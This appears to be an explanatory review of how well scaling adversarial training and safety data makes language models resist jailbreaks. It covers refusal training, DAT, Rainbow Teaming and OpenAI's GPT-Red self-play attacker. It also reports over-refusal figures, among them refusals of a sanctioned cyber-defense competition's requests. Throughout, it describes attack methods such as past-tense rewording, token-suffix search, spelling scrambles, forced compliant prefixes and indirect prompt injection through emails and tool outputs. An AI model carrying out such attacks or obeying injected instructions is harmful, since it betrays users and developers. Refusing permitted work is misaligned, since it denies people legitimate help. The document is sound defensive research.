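# Diminishing returns from scaling adversarial training and safety data for language models

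## What safety data and adversarial training are, and how their returns are measured

Developers train large language models to refuse certain requests, such as requests for help with making a weapon or running a fraud. Safety data are the training examples that show a model how to respond to such requests. A jailbreak rephrases a forbidden request or adds text to it so that the model complies. The usual countermeasure is adversarial training, in which the developer looks for inputs that make the current model fail, trains the model on them, and repeats the process. Each round requires examples and computing power, and researchers disagree about how much the later rounds improve safety.

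There is less dispute that defences have improved but still fail. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes adversarial training against diverse attacks as "a standard but flawed defense". One recent competition found more than 60,000 successful exploits against 19 deployed AI systems, although developers have also made successful attacks take much more work. How the improvement changes with further effort remains an open question.

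### How a model learns to refuse

A language model writes its answer one token at a time (a token is a word or a piece of one), and at each step it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Refusal training changes those probabilities. In the simplest version, supervised fine-tuning, the developer pairs a harmful request $x$ with a written refusal $\bar y$ and adjusts the model's parameters $\theta$ to make this quantity small:

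$$-\sum_t \log \pi_\theta(\bar y_t \mid x, \bar y_{<t})$$

Here $\pi_\theta(\bar y_t \mid x, \bar y_{<t})$ is the probability that the model assigns to the next token of the refusal, given the request and the refusal's earlier tokens. The sum is zero only when the model assigns that exact refusal a probability of 1. Developers also use reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare answers and training shifts the model toward the ones they prefer.

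These methods work well on plainly worded requests. Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026) observe in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* that a model may withstand an elaborate machine-optimised attack yet answer the same request rephrased in the past tense or translated into another language. Such prompts are ordinary, but they lie outside the examples the model trained on.

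The training is also weak on the answer side, because the sum above covers only the written refusal and puts no direct pressure on what the model writes if its answer starts some other way. Akhondzadeh, Zargarbashi and Bojchevski (2026) tested this in *Adversarial Self-Distillation* on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, an open model that had already gone through adversarial training. When they forced its answer to begin with a few compliant words, its refusals dropped sharply, so a model can learn to start with a refusal without learning to return to one after it has started to comply.

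### The adversarial training loop

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote adversarial training for image classifiers as a min-max problem, one optimisation nested inside another. Akhondzadeh and colleagues carry it over to jailbreaks. In simplified notation, their version is

$$\min_{\theta}\ \underset{x}{\text{average}}\ \Big[\max_{x' \in \mathcal{A}(x)} S_\theta(x, x')\Big]$$

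In this objective, the attacker turns a harmful request $x$ into an altered prompt $x'$. $S_\theta(x, x')$ is the share of attempts on which the model, given $x'$, writes an answer that substantively helps with the original request. The attacker picks the alteration with the highest share from $\mathcal{A}(x)$, the set of all alterations open to them. The developer looks for the parameters $\theta$ that minimize the average of this highest share over harmful requests.

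Nobody can solve this problem exactly, so training alternates between two steps. The inner step runs an attack against the current model, and the outer step trains the model on the prompts the attack found, typically by fine-tuning it to refuse them. Then the attack runs again, because prompts that broke the old model may no longer break the new one. Rerunning the attack distinguishes adversarial training from training on a fixed set of red-team data, which consists of attack prompts that people wrote or models generated earlier to find failures.

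Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, ran the adversarial training loop on models of 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters, mostly on classification tasks such as spotting spam. In each round they attacked a random part of the training set and added 200 newly attacked examples to a growing pool. They then mixed examples from the pool with clean ones to make a set of 1,000, trained on it and saved a copy of the model for testing. They included clean examples because a model that sees only attacks can start to treat every input as an attack, which in chatbots leads to over-refusal, where the model turns down harmless requests. Hu and colleagues guard against this with a penalty that grows as the model's answers to ordinary prompts move away from its earlier ones.

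The formula fits images better than text. With images, researchers can define the attacker's options exactly (no pixel may change by more than a set amount) and follow gradients, the directions in which small changes raise the model's error fastest. Mądry and colleagues could therefore guarantee that if the loss is small for every permitted change, no permitted change fools the classifier. With text, the set $\mathcal{A}(x)$ has no such exact boundary, because it contains every rewording that keeps the harmful intent. Tokens are also discrete, so a search has to try a great many candidates. Some researchers reduce this computation by perturbing the numerical vectors into which the model converts its tokens. With both images and text, the "max" in the formula is in practice the highest loss that the developer's attack found, so the guarantee holds only to the extent that the attack found the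 worst case.

Hu and colleagues divide the remaining error into the failure to find the worst alteration of a given prompt and the failure to have the right prompts in the first place. The second error arises because developers minimise the risk over a finite dataset and hope it approximates the risk over all the harmful prompts people might write. Much of the argument about diminishing returns is over which error is larger.

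### Three meanings of "diminishing returns"

The usual measure is the attack success rate, but its definition varies, so two papers can report very different numbers for defences of similar strength. The rate can be the share of attempts that succeed. *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026), for example, averages over five attempts with each jailbreak prompt. It can also be the share of harmful requests for which at least one attempt succeeds. If every attempt has an independent 10% chance of success, the first rate is 10% and the second, after five attempts, is about 41%. Howe and colleagues count only examples that the model handled correctly before the attack, so that errors it would have made anyway are not counted as successful attacks.

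Suppose a developer keeps to one definition and doubles the safety data three times. The table shows two invented outcomes. The attack success rate approaches zero in one and levels off at 5% in the other, however much data is added.

| Training examples | Attack success, no floor | Failures removed by the doubling | Attack success, 5% floor | Failures removed by the doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
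| 1,000 | 40% | | 40% | |
| 2,000 | 20% | 50% | 22.5% | 44% |
| 4,000 | 10% | 50% | 13.75% | 39% |
| 8,000 | 5% | 50% | 9.4% | 32% |

Returns diminish in both columns when measured in percentage points per added example. In the column without a floor, the first doubling removes 20 points with a thousand added examples, while the last removes 5 points with four thousand, or 1.25 points per thousand. Almost any learning process shows this pattern, so a developer learns very little from hearing only that "gains are shrinking."

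A stricter measure of diminishing returns is the fraction of the remaining failures that each doubling of the data removes. Without a floor, that fraction stays at one half for as long as the pattern lasts, so a developer who can keep doubling the data can make attack success as low as they like. With the floor, it falls from 44% to 39% to 32% and keeps falling, which ought to change how much a developer budgets for more data.

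The remaining sense concerns how much compute an attacker needs to reach a fixed success rate as the defender uses more compute for adversarial training. If the attacker must double its compute each time the defender does, neither side gains an advantage. If the attacker needs only 1.4 times as much, the defender loses ground, even though each round of training still lowers the success rate of an attacker with fixed compute. Howe and colleagues measured this balance and found that it favoured the attacker at every model size they studied.

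That outcome can occur even when each doubling of defence compute brings the same proportional gain. Suppose attack success falls in proportion to $d^{-b}$ as defence compute $d$ grows, and rises in proportion to $a^{g}$ as attack compute $a$ grows (a fair approximation only while success is well below 100%). Success then stays fixed if $a$ grows as $d^{\,b/g}$. With $b = 1$, as in the column without a floor, and $g = 2$, an attacker can offset a doubling of defence compute by increasing attack compute by a factor of $2^{1/2}$, or about 1.4. The developer's own chart would still show failures halving with each doubling of defence compute.

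### Reading the curves

The column without a floor follows a power law, $A(n) = k\,n^{-b}$, where $A$ is attack success, $n$ is the amount of data, $k$ is a constant and $b$ is the scaling exponent. Doubling the data multiplies attack success by $2^{-b}$. Here it halves attack success, so $b$ is 1. The other column adds a constant floor $c$ of 5%, giving $A(n) = c + k\,n^{-b}$.

On ordinary axes both curves drop steeply and then level off, and a reader cannot tell which is heading for zero and which for 5%. A log-log plot separates them. Equal distances on it represent equal ratios, so each doubling of data moves a point the same distance to the right, and each halving of attack success moves it the same distance down. A power law becomes a straight line, $\log A = \log k - b \log n$, with slope $-b$, and a floor bends that line toward the horizontal. In the invented example, the slope between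 neighbouring points flattens from −0.83 to −0.71 to −0.55.

Measured exponents tend to be much smaller than 1. In *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017) trained models for translation, language modelling, image recognition and speech on increasing amounts of data. They found exponents of roughly 0.07 to 0.35 for ordinary error, with no attacker involved. Halving the error takes about seven times the data at an exponent of 0.35, and about 20,000 times at 0.07. A curve with an exponent of 0.07 is still straight on a log-log plot, but on a limited budget it is effectively a plateau. Hestness and colleagues also describe a flat stretch at the start of many curves, where the model has too little data to do better than guess, so early points can make the benefit of more data look smaller than it is.

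Telling a bend from a straight line also takes more test data than it may seem. Hu and colleagues tested on 100 harmful behaviours. With one attempt at each, the gap between 5% and 9.4% at the bottom of the table would be only four or five requests, which chance alone could produce.

Some curves fit neither shape. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) compared 36 image models whose ordinary training sets ranged from 1.2 million to 22 billion images. Attack success fell by about 3.2 percentage points for each tenfold increase in data, or from about 36% to 23% over the whole range on the paper's fitted line. Because each tenfold increase removes the same number of points, it removes a growing share of the remaining failures. Returns therefore increase on the proportional measure, while the return per added image falls sharply,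 so a claim about diminishing returns needs to specify its measure. Models with more data also tended to be larger, so some of the improvement may come from model size.

### Where the question came from

The question of how much data robustness needs arose in image classification. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, analysed a toy problem in which a learner must assign a new point to one of two overlapping clouds of points in $d$ dimensions. In the setting they chose, a single example is enough to reduce the error to 1%. If an adversary may shift every coordinate by up to $\varepsilon$, the number of examples needed rises to the order of $\varepsilon^2\sqrt{d}$, and they proved that no learning algorithm could succeed with far fewer.

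Their experiments supported this. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, their adversarially trained network correctly classified 47% of attacked test images, about 50 percentage points less than for attacked training images. Much of the resistance it had learned did not carry over to new images.

The penalty depends on the data, though. For inputs made of near-binary values, like black-and-white digits, Schmidt and colleagues showed that a simple rounding step removes it. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data* (Zhai, Cai and colleagues, 2019) argues that much of the extra data can be unlabeled, which makes it far cheaper. *More Data Can Expand the Generalization Gap* (Chen, Min and colleagues, 2020) proves for some simple models that more data can at first widen the gap between robust and ordinary classifiers.

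Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, later fitted curves with a floor to adversarial training on CIFAR-10. They predicted that accuracy under attack would level off near 90%, and that matching human performance would take about $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations. The floor moved with the quality of the training images. Part of it also came from the test, because roughly a tenth of the attacked images had changed so much that people no longer agreed with the original label. A jailbreak curve can have a floor for the same reason if the automated judge mislabels some harmless answers as harmful.

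### The positions and the disputes

According to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), developers of language models increasingly combine safeguards in training, in deployment and in monitoring after release. The disagreement is over where the next unit of money or compute does the most good.

Hu and colleagues argue that training prompts cover too little of the natural range of harmful requests, and that wider coverage will keep lowering attack success. OpenAI's approach in *GPT‑Red* (2026), an automated attacker built to find failures in the company's own models, is based on the expectation that training against ever stronger attackers will keep improving robustness. The measurements of Howe and colleagues support the more pessimistic view that, at a given model size, attackers gain more than defenders when both add compute. Others would rather put resources into guard classifiers,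 which are separate models that read inputs and outputs and block harmful ones, and into fast patches for new attacks.

These positions differ on four factual questions. The first is how soon the gains from added safety examples flatten. The second is transfer, meaning whether training on some attacks lowers the success of attacks that were absent from training, especially those that use a different method altogether. The third is how much over-refusal the training causes. In *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026), models refused 12.2% of 2,390 requests, all from a sanctioned cyber-defense competition. The fourth is how well the training protects against a persistent attacker. A low success rate per attempt may offer very little protection against someone who tries again after every refusal and changes method along the way.

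## The case that wider data coverage keeps lowering attack success

Some jailbreaks are so simple that missing training data is the obvious explanation. In *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?*, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2024) used a language model to reword 100 harmful requests as questions about the past, up to 20 times each. OpenAI's GPT-4o complied with 1% of the direct requests, but for 88% of them it gave a harmful answer to at least one past-tense rewording. R2D2, an open model adversarially trained against machine-optimised suffixes, did so for 98%.

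Attacks on GPT-3.5 Turbo had succeeded for 74% of the requests. The researchers then fine-tuned it on ordinary conversations and 394 past-tense rewordings of half of the requests, each paired with a refusal. When refusals made up 2% of the training examples, attack success was 24% on the other half of the requests, which were absent from the training data. At 5%, attack success fell to zero, but the model also refused harmless requests more often.

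Supporters of wider coverage think that many remaining jailbreaks are gaps of this kind, and that a developer can fill them in bulk without knowing beforehand what each one looks like. The most developed version of this idea is Distributional Adversarial Training (DAT), which Hu and colleagues introduced in February 2026.

### Two errors and two kinds of prompt

To define the two errors, Hu and colleagues compare two averages of the model's loss, each taken with every prompt in its worst version. The population robust risk covers all the harmful prompts that people might write, and the empirical robust risk covers only the developer's $N$ examples:

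$$R_{\text{pop}}(\theta)=\underset{(x,y)\sim \tilde q}{\mathbb{E}}\Big[\max_{\delta}\,\ell_\theta(x+\delta,\,y)\Big] \qquad R_{\text{emp}}(\theta)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\max_{\delta}\,\ell_\theta(x_i+\delta,\,y_i)$$

Here $x$ is a prompt, $y$ is a harmful response to it, and $\delta$ is a perturbation of the prompt. The loss $\ell_\theta$ is high when the model with parameters $\theta$ is likely to give the harmful response. The distribution $\tilde q$ is over natural-language pairs of a prompt and a harmful response, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over it.

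A weak search for $\delta$ makes both quantities look smaller than they are. A better attack algorithm reduces this optimisation error. The approximation error is the difference between the two averages. It can remain even with a perfect search, because a thorough search around a present-tense prompt may never reach the same request in the past tense. Hu and colleagues argue that earlier work concentrated on optimisation error and neglected approximation error. In support, they cite Schmidt and colleagues' finding that robustness can require far more data.

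They draw a matching distinction between data-specific and model-specific prompts. A data-specific prompt has a high probability under $\tilde q$, meaning that a harmful response would plausibly follow it in ordinary text. Since developers train their models on much the same text, such a prompt should work on many models. A model-specific prompt would rarely lead to harmful text in ordinary writing but happens to do so in one particular model. The standard example is a near-gibberish string that a search algorithm has tuned to one model, and such strings should transfer poorly to others.

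Hu and colleagues built attacks against Llama3-8B and tried them on five other models. Prompts from a diffusion language model, which DAT uses as its source of training data, transferred much better than prompts from GCG, which searches for effective strings of tokens, or Best-of-N, which randomly scrambles spelling and capitals. The diffusion prompts were also the most varied. If this pattern holds, one broad set of prompts could expose weaknesses that many models share, and developers would not have to find them separately in each one.

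### How the method works

DAT starts from a harmful response and finds prompts that would naturally lead to it, the reverse of how an ordinary chatbot works. A diffusion language model can do this because it is trained to fill in missing tokens anywhere in a text. The developer holds the response fixed, leaves the prompt blank and has the model fill it in. Because the filling-in is random, each run gives a different prompt.

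Hu and colleagues took 100 harmful behaviours from HarmBench, a public benchmark, each paired with a response that complies. For each response, they sampled 1,000 prompts from LLaDA-8B-Base, an open diffusion model. Many prompts were badly written or ineffective, so they ran each one on the model they were protecting, had an automated judge score the answer for harmfulness, and kept the 16 highest-scoring prompts per behaviour, for a total of 1,600 training prompts.

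The remaining stage deals with the optimisation error by perturbing the prompt's embeddings, the numerical vectors that stand for its tokens. For each training prompt, DAT looks for the shift $\delta$ that makes this quantity largest:

$$\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x+\delta) - \log \pi_\theta(\bar y \mid x+\delta)$$

The first term rises as the harmful response $y$ becomes more likely, and the second lowers the total as the refusal $\bar y$ becomes more likely. The search took 20 steps for Llama3-8B and 40 for Qwen2.5-14B. Training then adjusts the model's parameters to reduce the same quantity, so that the refusal is more likely than the harmful response even under the shift. The objective also includes the penalty on changed answers to ordinary prompts.

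This last stage came from an existing method, continuous adversarial training (CAT), which perturbs embeddings in the same way. Hu and colleagues used a lightly modified version of CAT both inside DAT and as a baseline, and they matched the number of parameter updates across the models they trained. The comparison between CAT and DAT therefore comes close to isolating the effect of the new prompts.

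### What the theorem guarantees

Hu and colleagues also prove a bound on how far the diffusion model can mislead the developer:

$$\big|R_{\text{pop}}(\theta)-R_{\text{diff}}(\theta)\big| \le 2M\varepsilon$$

$R_{\text{diff}}$ is the same average loss as $R_{\text{pop}}$, except that the prompts come from the diffusion model. $M$ is the largest absolute value the loss can take. The theorem assumes that, averaged over harmful responses, the total variation distance between the true distribution of prompts and the diffusion model's distribution is at most $\varepsilon$. Total variation distance is the largest gap between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any one set of prompts. It ranges from 0, when the distributions are identical, to 1, when they do not overlap.

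If a quantity always lies between $-M$ and $M$, its averages under two distributions differ by at most $2M$ times the total variation distance between them. Applying this to each harmful response and averaging proves the bound. For example, with $M=1$ and $\varepsilon=0.05$, the true risk and the surrogate risk differ by at most 0.1.

The bound then depends on $\varepsilon$, and Hu and colleagues assume a value for it without measuring one. Nobody knows the true distribution of prompts that lead to harmful responses, so the diffusion model can't be compared with it. Small differences at each token also accumulate in the total variation over a long prompt, so $\varepsilon$ could be large even for a good generator. At $\varepsilon=1$ the bound is $2M$, which is uninformative because any two numbers between $-M$ and $M$ differ by at most that much. The bound also assumes a finite $M$. Hu and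 colleagues note that clipping the loss would provide one, but in their experiments they removed the loss thresholds that CAT had used, because robustness improved without them.

The theorem also describes a somewhat different procedure from the one used in the experiments. It covers prompts drawn without selection from the diffusion model, whereas the training used the most effective 16 in every 1,000, and it does not limit the error from having only a few samples. A deeper limitation is that $R_{\text{pop}}$ weights prompts by how common they are. A style that makes up one in a million harmful prompts hardly affects the average, yet an attacker who finds it can use it every time. The bound is a reason to want a better generator, but it does not show that this generator is good enough, or that low average risk means safety from an attacker who searches for rare prompts that work.

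### Results against the test attacks

The experiments support this case more strongly than the theorem does. Hu and colleagues tested their models on 100 harmful requests from another benchmark, JailbreakBench, using five attacks. Three were GCG, Best-of-N and fresh prompts from the diffusion method. The other two were PAIR, in which a second language model keeps rewriting the request, and direct sampling, which gives the model the plain request 1,000 times. The table shows the share of requests for which at least one attempt succeeded on Llama3-8B. MixAT, the strongest rival, trains on both embedding perturbations and token-level attacks.

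| Training | GCG | PAIR | Best-of-N | Direct | Diffusion prompts | Any attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 39% | 30% | 99% | 33% | 98% | 100% |
| CAT | 4% | 13% | 0% | 0% | 88% | 88% |
| MixAT | 4% | 3% | 2% | 1% | 77% | 77% |
| Diffusion prompts without perturbations | 20% | 13% | 88% | 4% | 23% | 88% |
| DAT | 8% | 8% | 0% | 2% | 32% | 36% |

The main result, in the last column, is that at least one attack succeeded for 36% of requests against DAT, compared with 77% for MixAT. On Qwen2.5-14B, the figures were 18% and 75%.

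Nearly all of DAT's advantage comes from the diffusion prompts, though, which raised MixAT's combined figure to 77%. On the other four attacks, MixAT did about as well as DAT or slightly better. DAT had trained on prompts from the same kind of generator, so although the test requests came from a different benchmark, the prompts were new variants of a familiar attack. CAT and MixAT had not seen that attack family in training. The result shows that a developer can greatly reduce a broad and serious weakness by training on samples of it, but a fairer comparison of the methods would need an attack family new to all of them.

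Hu and colleagues did not test past-tense rewording or translation, though both would have been natural choices. They also limited coverage by capping training sequences at 128 tokens, roughly a paragraph, which excluded long role-play prompts and conversations that build up over many turns.

The fourth row of the table further complicates the coverage argument. Training on the diffusion prompts alone cut the success rate of new diffusion prompts to 23%, but Best-of-N still succeeded on 88% of requests. Best-of-N scrambles spelling, which is rare in natural text, so a generator that imitates natural text will seldom produce similar prompts. CAT, which used perturbations without the diffusion prompts, showed the opposite pattern. Hu and colleagues conclude that a defence must reduce both errors, and their data support this better than the simpler claim that all remaining jailbreaks come from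 gaps in the data.

### More prompts and better prompts

Hu and colleagues tested whether wider coverage keeps lowering attack success by varying the number of diffusion prompts per behaviour. They tested Llama3-8B against the diffusion attack, the strongest in their suite, and attack success fell from 54% with one prompt per behaviour to 22% with sixteen. If the fall followed a power law, the scaling exponent was about 0.32 and each doubling removed about 20% of the remaining failures. That is a fast decline by the standards of machine learning, with an exponent near the top of the range that Hestness and colleagues found for ordinary error.

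The curve is also short, covering only the four doublings from one prompt per behaviour to 16. A power law with no floor fits its two ends no better than a curve that levels off at 10%. At 32 prompts per behaviour, the two curves predict attack success of about 18% and 19%, a difference of one request in a test set of 100. At 1,024 prompts, they predict about 6% and 12%. The experiment stops too early to show which curve is right, which a developer would need to know before deciding whether to pay for a thousand prompts per behaviour.

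The level of the curve is also uncertain. It ends at 22% attack success with sixteen prompts per behaviour, but DAT had 32% against the same attack in the main comparison. The models used for the curve complied with about 40% of the prompts in a helpfulness test, compared with 46% for the model in the main comparison, and this extra caution may explain part of the difference.

The choice of prompts mattered as much as their number. Hu and colleagues trained one model on the 16 most effective of the 1,000 samples per behaviour and another on the 16 least effective. At equal levels of compliance, the diffusion attack succeeded on 22% of requests against the first model and 61% against the second. Training on a single well-chosen prompt per behaviour gave a success rate of 54%, still lower than training on the 16 least effective.

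This rules out the crude version of the coverage view, in which any additional prompts help. Hu and colleagues go further and take it as evidence that training prompts have to be data-specific. The experiment doesn't quite establish that, because they ranked the prompts by how well they worked on the same model they then trained. The best sixteen may have been typical of natural language, or they may have hit this model's particular weaknesses. A model also learns little from a prompt it already refuses. Ranking the prompts on one model and training a different one would help separate these explanations.

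The filter ranks prompts by quality, so a developer who keeps more of the same 1,000 samples has to accept worse prompts. Getting twice as many prompts of the same quality requires sampling and testing about twice as many candidates, and the 1,600 training prompts already required 100,000.

### Coverage without a diffusion model

If wider coverage lowers attack success, other ways of widening the data should help too. In *Forewarned is Forearmed*, Liu, Sheng and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to place harmful requests inside harmless-looking scenarios. They then trained a series of copies, penalizing each one for producing text whose embeddings were close to those of earlier copies' text, which pushed each round's data away from what earlier rounds had covered.

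Their comparison holds the amount of data nearly constant. They trained Llama-3.1-8B on either 3,000 of these examples or 3,000 simple rewrites of harmful requests, then measured the share of attacks that drew a harmful and detailed answer. GPTFUZZER, an attack that mutates known jailbreak templates, succeeded 76% of the time on the original model, 82% after training on the simple rewrites, and 4% after training on the more varied examples. Neither set helped much by itself on Qwen2.5-7B, but when added to an existing safety dataset, the varied examples reduced GPTFUZZER's success to 10%, while the rewrites left it at 94%. This is good evidence that coverage matters separately from the number of examples.

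The same experiments also show limits to coverage. ReNeLLM, which nests a request inside another task, still succeeded 78% of the time on Llama-3.1-8B and 92% on Qwen2.5-7B after training on the varied data alone, even though Liu and colleagues cite it as one of the attacks whose disguises inspired their method. They tried up to ten rounds of expansion and settled on six. Attack success kept falling after the sixth round, but more slowly, and each round took longer to compute than the last.

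Image classification has a much longer record. In *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, Wang, Pang and colleagues (2023) replaced an older image generator with a newer one and raised the best accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 by 4.58 percentage points, to 70.69%, with generated images as the only extra data. Bartoldson and colleagues later reached 74% with a larger compute budget and 300 million generated images, up from 50 million in earlier work. Better data and more data both helped, but the later gain was small for the extra data and compute it required.

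Bartoldson and colleagues also found that the best way to divide extra compute between a larger model and more images depends on the quality of the image generator. With their poorest generator, most of the increase should go to the larger model, while with a good one, model size and the number of images should grow at nearly the same rate. If text behaves similarly, the return on additional safety data will depend heavily on the generator that produces it. DAT's 1,600 prompts are too few to show whether it does.

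### How much of a model's weakness comes from its data

The idea of data-specific prompts depends on the assumption that models with similar training data have similar weaknesses. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) tested this directly in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*. They pretrained three 1-billion-parameter models separately on each of 25 datasets, then safety-trained two copies of each model on the same examples in different random orders, for a total of 150 models. They sampled 20 answers from each model to each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts and compared how often each prompt got past each model's refusals.

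Two models from the same pretraining run had almost identical weaknesses, with a correlation of 0.98 across prompts. The correlation was 0.81 for models from different runs on the same data and 0.78 for models trained on different data. The last figure supports Hu and colleagues because it means that many prompts work or fail whichever model receives them. But sharing a pretraining dataset raised the correlation only slightly, much less than sharing a run did. When a prompt broke one model at least 90% of the time, it did the same to another model from the same run in 75% of cases, and to a model from a different run on the same data in 61%.

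Data had more influence on how often a model failed. The choice of pretraining dataset accounted for roughly half of the variation in the models' overall failure rates, with a wide uncertainty range of 12% to 70%. Chang and colleagues used small models and varied the pretraining data far more than the safety data, so they did not measure the effect of adding safety examples. Their results do make it unlikely that all weaknesses are data-specific. A broad generator can supply the prompts that work on most models, but a developer can find the weaknesses specific to one pretraining run only by attacking the resulting model. DAT already does some of this through its filter and perturbations, so its results cannot be attributed to coverage alone.

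## The case for training against automated attackers that improve with the model

As a model trains, the weaknesses specific to it change, so attacks found earlier go out of date. Supporters of automated attackers think this explains much of why robustness curves flatten. They say a fixed set of attacks stops helping once the model refuses them, while an attacker that improves with the model keeps finding new failures to train on. OpenAI makes this case for GPT-Red, arguing that existing sets of attack prompts are so limited that a model soon overfits to their patterns and stays vulnerable to attackers who adapt.

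### Rainbow Teaming and the repeated search

An experiment in *Rainbow Teaming* (Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues, 2024) shows how misleading a fixed set of attacks can be. The program automates the search for attack prompts and forces variety by keeping a grid of ten risk categories by ten attack styles. Each of the 100 cells holds the best prompt found so far for that combination. At each step, a language model rewrites a prompt from one cell to fit a second cell. The target model answers the new prompt, and a judge model compares that answer with the target's answer to the second cell's current prompt. The prompt that drew the more unsafe answer stays in the second cell.

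The program also discards rewrites that are too similar to the original. Without that filter, 99% of the prompts in the finished grid succeeded, up from 92%, but many were near-copies of one another, which makes them poor training data.

After 2,000 steps of the search against Llama 2-chat 7B, an open model from Meta, about 92% of the prompts in the grid led to unsafe answers. Samvelyan and colleagues ran the search 15 times and fine-tuned the model on 1,200 prompts from 12 of the runs, each paired with a refusal. On the 300 prompts from the other three runs, the attack success rate fell from 92% to 0.3%, about one prompt. Scores on tests of mathematics and general knowledge barely changed.

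However, the search had tailored those 300 prompts to the model as it was before fine-tuning. When Samvelyan and colleagues ran the search again on the fine-tuned model, 39% of the prompts in the new grid succeeded. Training had more than halved the attacker's success, but the results on the held-out prompts made the problem look almost solved. Samvelyan and colleagues expected further rounds of search and training to lower the figure again, but they did not run them, so their experiment measures the attacker's success only before and after one round of training.

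Their results also give some evidence that attacks found against more robust models are more useful. Prompts found against Llama 2-chat 7B worked about two thirds of the time on two less robust models, Mistral 7B and Vicuna 7B, while those found against Mistral 7B worked only 1% of the time on Llama 2-chat. If this pattern is general, each improvement in the defender also improves the next batch of training data.

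Meta quickly adopted the method, and *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (Samvelyan, 2024) reports that it helped evaluate and improve the safety of the Llama 3 models. But by the end of a new search against Llama 3-Instruct 8B, about 92% of the attack prompts still succeeded, the same as for Llama 2-chat 7B.

### How GPT-Red trains

Rainbow Teaming's attacker, the language model that rewrites the prompts, does not change as the grid fills up. OpenAI trains the attacker as well as the model, mostly on prompt injections, in which someone inserts instructions that conflict with those of the developer or user. A direct injection arrives in a chat message, while an indirect one is in material that the model reads while doing a task, such as an email or a web page.

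The method is self-play reinforcement learning, in which attacker and defender train against each other and each becomes more likely to repeat behaviour that earned a reward. One round goes as follows:

1. The program picks a task and a defender model.
2. It picks the place in the task where the attack will go, along with a goal for the attacker, such as getting the defender to leak simulated private data.
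3. The attacker writes a draft, tries it on the defender, reads the response and revises. After as many tries as its budget allows, it submits one final attack.
4. Automated checks look for attacks that break the rules, which earn nothing.
5. The final attack goes into the task, and the defender carries on from that point.
6. The attacker earns a reward if it reached its goal. The defender earns one for resisting the attack and completing the original task.
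7. Reinforcement learning updates both models.

In terms of the min-max objective, self-play replaces a separate search for each prompt with a single attacker whose parameters $\phi$ the developer also trains:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \max_{\phi}\ \underset{x}{\text{average}}\ S_\theta(x, x'_\phi)$$

Here $x$ is a task, $x'_\phi$ is the attacker's altered version of it, and $S_\theta$ is again the success rate per attempt. The attacker can use what it learns on one task to attack the next, unlike a search that starts afresh for every prompt. The formula simplifies the rewards by leaving out the defender's need to complete the task, which matters because a model that ignored every email would be safe from email attacks but useless as an assistant.

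OpenAI built most of the environments by converting tasks it already used to train its models, including web research, office work and coding. The program pauses the defender when it is about to read outside content and lets the attacker rewrite one tool response or a few unprotected files. New training tasks can therefore become attack scenarios with little extra work. For direct injections, the attacker writes a message that conflicts with a higher-priority instruction, and code often checks whether the defender violated that instruction. For jailbreaks, a rubric scores how close the defender's answer comes to the most harmful one possible.

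In early runs with a single defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow set of tricks. Adding many defenders with different strengths pushed it to look for each one's weaknesses. In one run against nine defenders, attacks that worked on one did not always work on the other eight. OpenAI started the attacker, GPT-Red, from GPT-5.5, its best model at the time, and trained it with about as much compute as in the reinforcement learning stage of its recent production models. This is the largest published training run devoted to safety.

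### What GPT-5.6 trained on and what OpenAI held out

OpenAI finished training GPT-Red before using it to generate prompt injections for training GPT-5.6, the model family it released in July 2026, so GPT-5.6 did not take part in this self-play. The attacker and the production model therefore improve in turns, one generation at a time. Earlier versions of GPT-Red had supplied attacks for previous models since GPT-5.2 or GPT-5.3 (OpenAI gives both starting points).

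To test whether the training carried over to new attacks, OpenAI ranked GPT-Red's attacks by success rate, trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half and tested it on the stronger half. It also held out one dataset from each area, such as web search, and the whole area of agentic coding, in which a model edits files and runs commands. Fewer than half of the attacks succeeded on these tests, and 11% succeeded on the test where the model did best. This is good progress against attacks chosen for their strength, but many still succeed. Some of these recorded successes may be grading errors, which OpenAI acknowledges in all its tests.

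Most of these attacks still came from GPT-Red, so they were largely new variants of known families, or known families in new settings. The clearest exception was a set of human-written attacks from a 2025 public competition. GPT-5.6 resisted all of them (one apparent success was a grading error). But people had written them against older models, and nobody revised them after seeing how GPT-5.6 responded.

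### How much each ingredient adds

OpenAI attributes the gains to scaling the attacker's search at inference time, the compute spent on self-play, and the range of training environments. The evidence is much stronger for some of these than for others.

OpenAI let an untrained attacker query a defender at inference time, either through independent tries or through a sequence in which it could learn from each response. In both cases, the share of tasks with at least one successful attack rose with the number of queries. The sequential attacker did better with the same number of queries, and its lead widened as that number grew. Training the attacker improved the results further. On ten data-theft scenarios, GPT-Red and an untrained GPT-5.5 did about equally well on the easy ones, but GPT-5.5 stalled on the harder ones while GPT-Red kept finding attacks. OpenAI reports that in a copy of the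 2025 competition, GPT-Red broke GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for the human competitors.

These numbers measure the attacker's performance. They show that more search finds more failures, which the argument requires. But real attackers can also search more, and Howe and colleagues' measurements suggest that additional compute helps attackers more than it helps defenders.

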